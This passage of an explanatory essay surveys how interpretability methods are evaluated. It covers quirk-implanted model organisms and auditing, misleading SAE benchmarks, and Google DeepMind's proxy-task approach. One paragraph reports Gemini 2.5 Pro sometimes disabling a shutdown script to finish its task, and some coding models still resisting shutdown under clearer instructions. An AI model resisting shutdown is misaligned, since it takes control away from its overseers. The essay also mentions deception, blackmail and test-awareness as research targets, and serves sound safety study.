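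Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured the difference with 61 models of about a billion parameters each. They gave each model one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They instilled each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that, with a few exceptions, models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

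Six of the methods added the quirk in an extra round of training after the model was finished, which is how researchers usually build such models. In the seventh, which was more realistic, the researchers took the public data from one stage of a model's original training, changed part of it to fit the quirk, and ran that stage again. They also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the replies of models that already had a quirk.

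They then tried several ways of finding the quirks, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained models and 16.3% of the time in their students. The rate was 5.6% for students whose teacher had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Quirks from the more realistic training also tended to be hard to find, though one simpler technique did well on the Italian food version.

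No simple rule predicted which models' quirks would be easy to find. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which should have made quirks harder to find, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Rankings of the training methods often changed with the quirk or the underlying model. These differences probably aren't random noise, because shuffling the order of the training data had little effect. However, the researchers checked this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to find anyway.

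Larger models with dangerous quirks may behave differently, but these results make it hard to trust a success on a single test model, however many prompts the researchers use. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a method on models built in several ways, including student models, and reporting how strongly each one shows its quirk. They also found that the best results usually required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk. An auditor of a new commercial model often won't have such a version.

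### When the numbers mislead

Better samples and stricter statistics don't help if researchers measure the wrong thing. Olah and Jermyn describe how researchers can define a metric, claim it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it very carefully. They call this a kind of "Cargo-Cult Science", because the error bars show how precisely researchers measured the metric, not whether it tracks the property.

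They also object that any single number hides most of the data. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four very different scatter plots with nearly the same averages, spreads and correlation. A single score for steering can hide differences in the same way. One method might halve the number of invented references on every topic, while another eliminates them on half the topics and changes nothing on the rest. If the topics are equally common and equally prone to inventions, both methods reduce invented references by 50% overall, but a user could rely only on the second, and only on the topics where it eliminates them.

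Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own team. An SAE is usually penalized in proportion to its total feature activation, which makes it understate strong activations. Anthropic's researchers tried a penalty based on tanh, which levels off as activations grow. In its simplest form, raising a feature's activation from 1 to 10 adds 9 to the usual penalty but only about 0.24 to the new one, since tanh(1) is about 0.76 and tanh(10) is almost exactly 1. The new penalty therefore puts little pressure on the SAE to shrink strong activations.

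The new SAEs did better on both of the usual scores, often by a wide margin. When their output replaced the model's own activations, they needed fewer active features to reach a given level of performance. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. Many more features were active very often, some on more than 10% of the data. The team couldn't fix this despite considerable effort, and reported in February 2024 that it had put the idea aside.

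In January 2025, Anthropic published a new recipe for training SAEs that again included a tanh penalty, along with a cut-off for each feature and other changes. The researchers called the overall setup an improvement but hadn't tested every choice separately. So looking at the features had exposed a real fault in the first version, but it hadn't shown that the penalty was a bad idea.

Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks provides more systematic evidence that scores can mislead. Chanin examined six tests from SAEBench, a standard collection. He repeated tests with different random seeds, and he also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them. He could then compare each SAE's benchmark score with how well it had recovered the true features, a check that suited three of the six tests.

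The best of these tests measures how well a few features can detect a concept. For concepts the SAEs could capture, its rank correlation with true quality was between about 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the settings. A second test removes the features most tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a probe for that category more than probes for other categories. At its standard setting, its score had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03).

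The third test starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting, the scores followed true quality fairly well on the main artificial model, but the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 on variations of it. The test also scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When researchers removed 500 features instead of 10, better SAEs tended to score worse.

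Chanin recommends abandoning the second and third tests. The others can separate very different SAEs but are less reliable at detecting small improvements, which are what researchers mostly want to measure. When he compared four similar SAEs, only 7 of 34 scores showed differences clearly larger than random variation, and on several benchmarks a different SAE scored best in each of three training runs. He couldn't run two of the six tests on his artificial activations, which may not closely resemble those of real language models.

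These results support Olah and Jermyn's complaint, but Chanin reached them through more measurement. He checked the benchmarks on cases where he knew the right answer, and browsing through features could not have replaced that check. His most reliable benchmark also used the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled, while the older version of the same test used five.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

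In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed judging methods by what they help people do. Researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. They then find a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that should show progress towards the goal. They check the proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them more confident that they were getting closer to the goal.

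The proposal came partly from disappointment. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' scores for accuracy and sparsity, but felt this had taught it little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable. It learned far more from practical tasks, including detecting harmful requests, where ordinary probes outperformed SAEs.

The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they didn't need to analyse its features or circuits. Other researchers later found that some coding models occasionally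 resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

A proxy task can also test whether researchers understand a model's behavior. They might predict that a small change to a prompt will stop a deceptive answer, then make the change and see whether it does. Google DeepMind doesn't want the evidence to consist only of interpretability concepts. A feature that activates most strongly on passages suggesting awareness of being tested is weaker evidence than a steering vector that measurably changes how often a model attempts blackmail.

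One criticism is that people will optimise the score. Google DeepMind raises this with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such statements but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the task without advancing the goal. That is sensible, but it doesn't tell them how to recognise when this has happened. The *Model Organism Lottery* makes the problem more pressing, since finding a quirk in a trained model is one of the team's examples of a proxy task.

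Another criticism is that proxy tasks undervalue understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability work can be judged by how much it teaches researchers about how a model works or by how much it improves a chosen metric, and that a method can do well by one standard and badly by the other. The essay warns that researchers who keep both standards will end up relying on the metric because it is easier to read. Projects that explain something real but improve the metric less than a prompt does will then disappear.

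In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks and says researchers are making progress towards it. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so asking for practical results within ten years may discourage the most important discoveries. The Google DeepMind team accepts that this might be true and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

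This objection has some force against using proxy tasks to choose what to study, but much less against using them to check a finding afterwards. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic mostly explores first and checks later. According to Google DeepMind, one project began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers explored for a month or two without a clear aim. They asked only later whether a direction they had found could make the model harder to manipulate. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way.

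### Where the two sides agree

Defenders of qualitative research don't reject measurement. Olah and Jermyn write that qualitative work can help researchers find the right quantities to measure, and by August 2024 Anthropic was building tests of interpretability. Google DeepMind allows researchers to explore freely for a limited time and then choose a task that tests what they found. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Google DeepMind and Gao, argues that each side is right about something important. The two sides disagree mainly about how long exploration should last and how much of the field should do it.

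Both sides would also want the imagined team to read some of its data after counting. Suppose a second feature reduces the invented references from 120 to 4, but someone reads 20 randomly chosen steered replies and finds that most ignore the question and apologise at length. The team has then learned that its definition of success was incomplete. It can add a measure of whether the reply answers the question, and test both features again.
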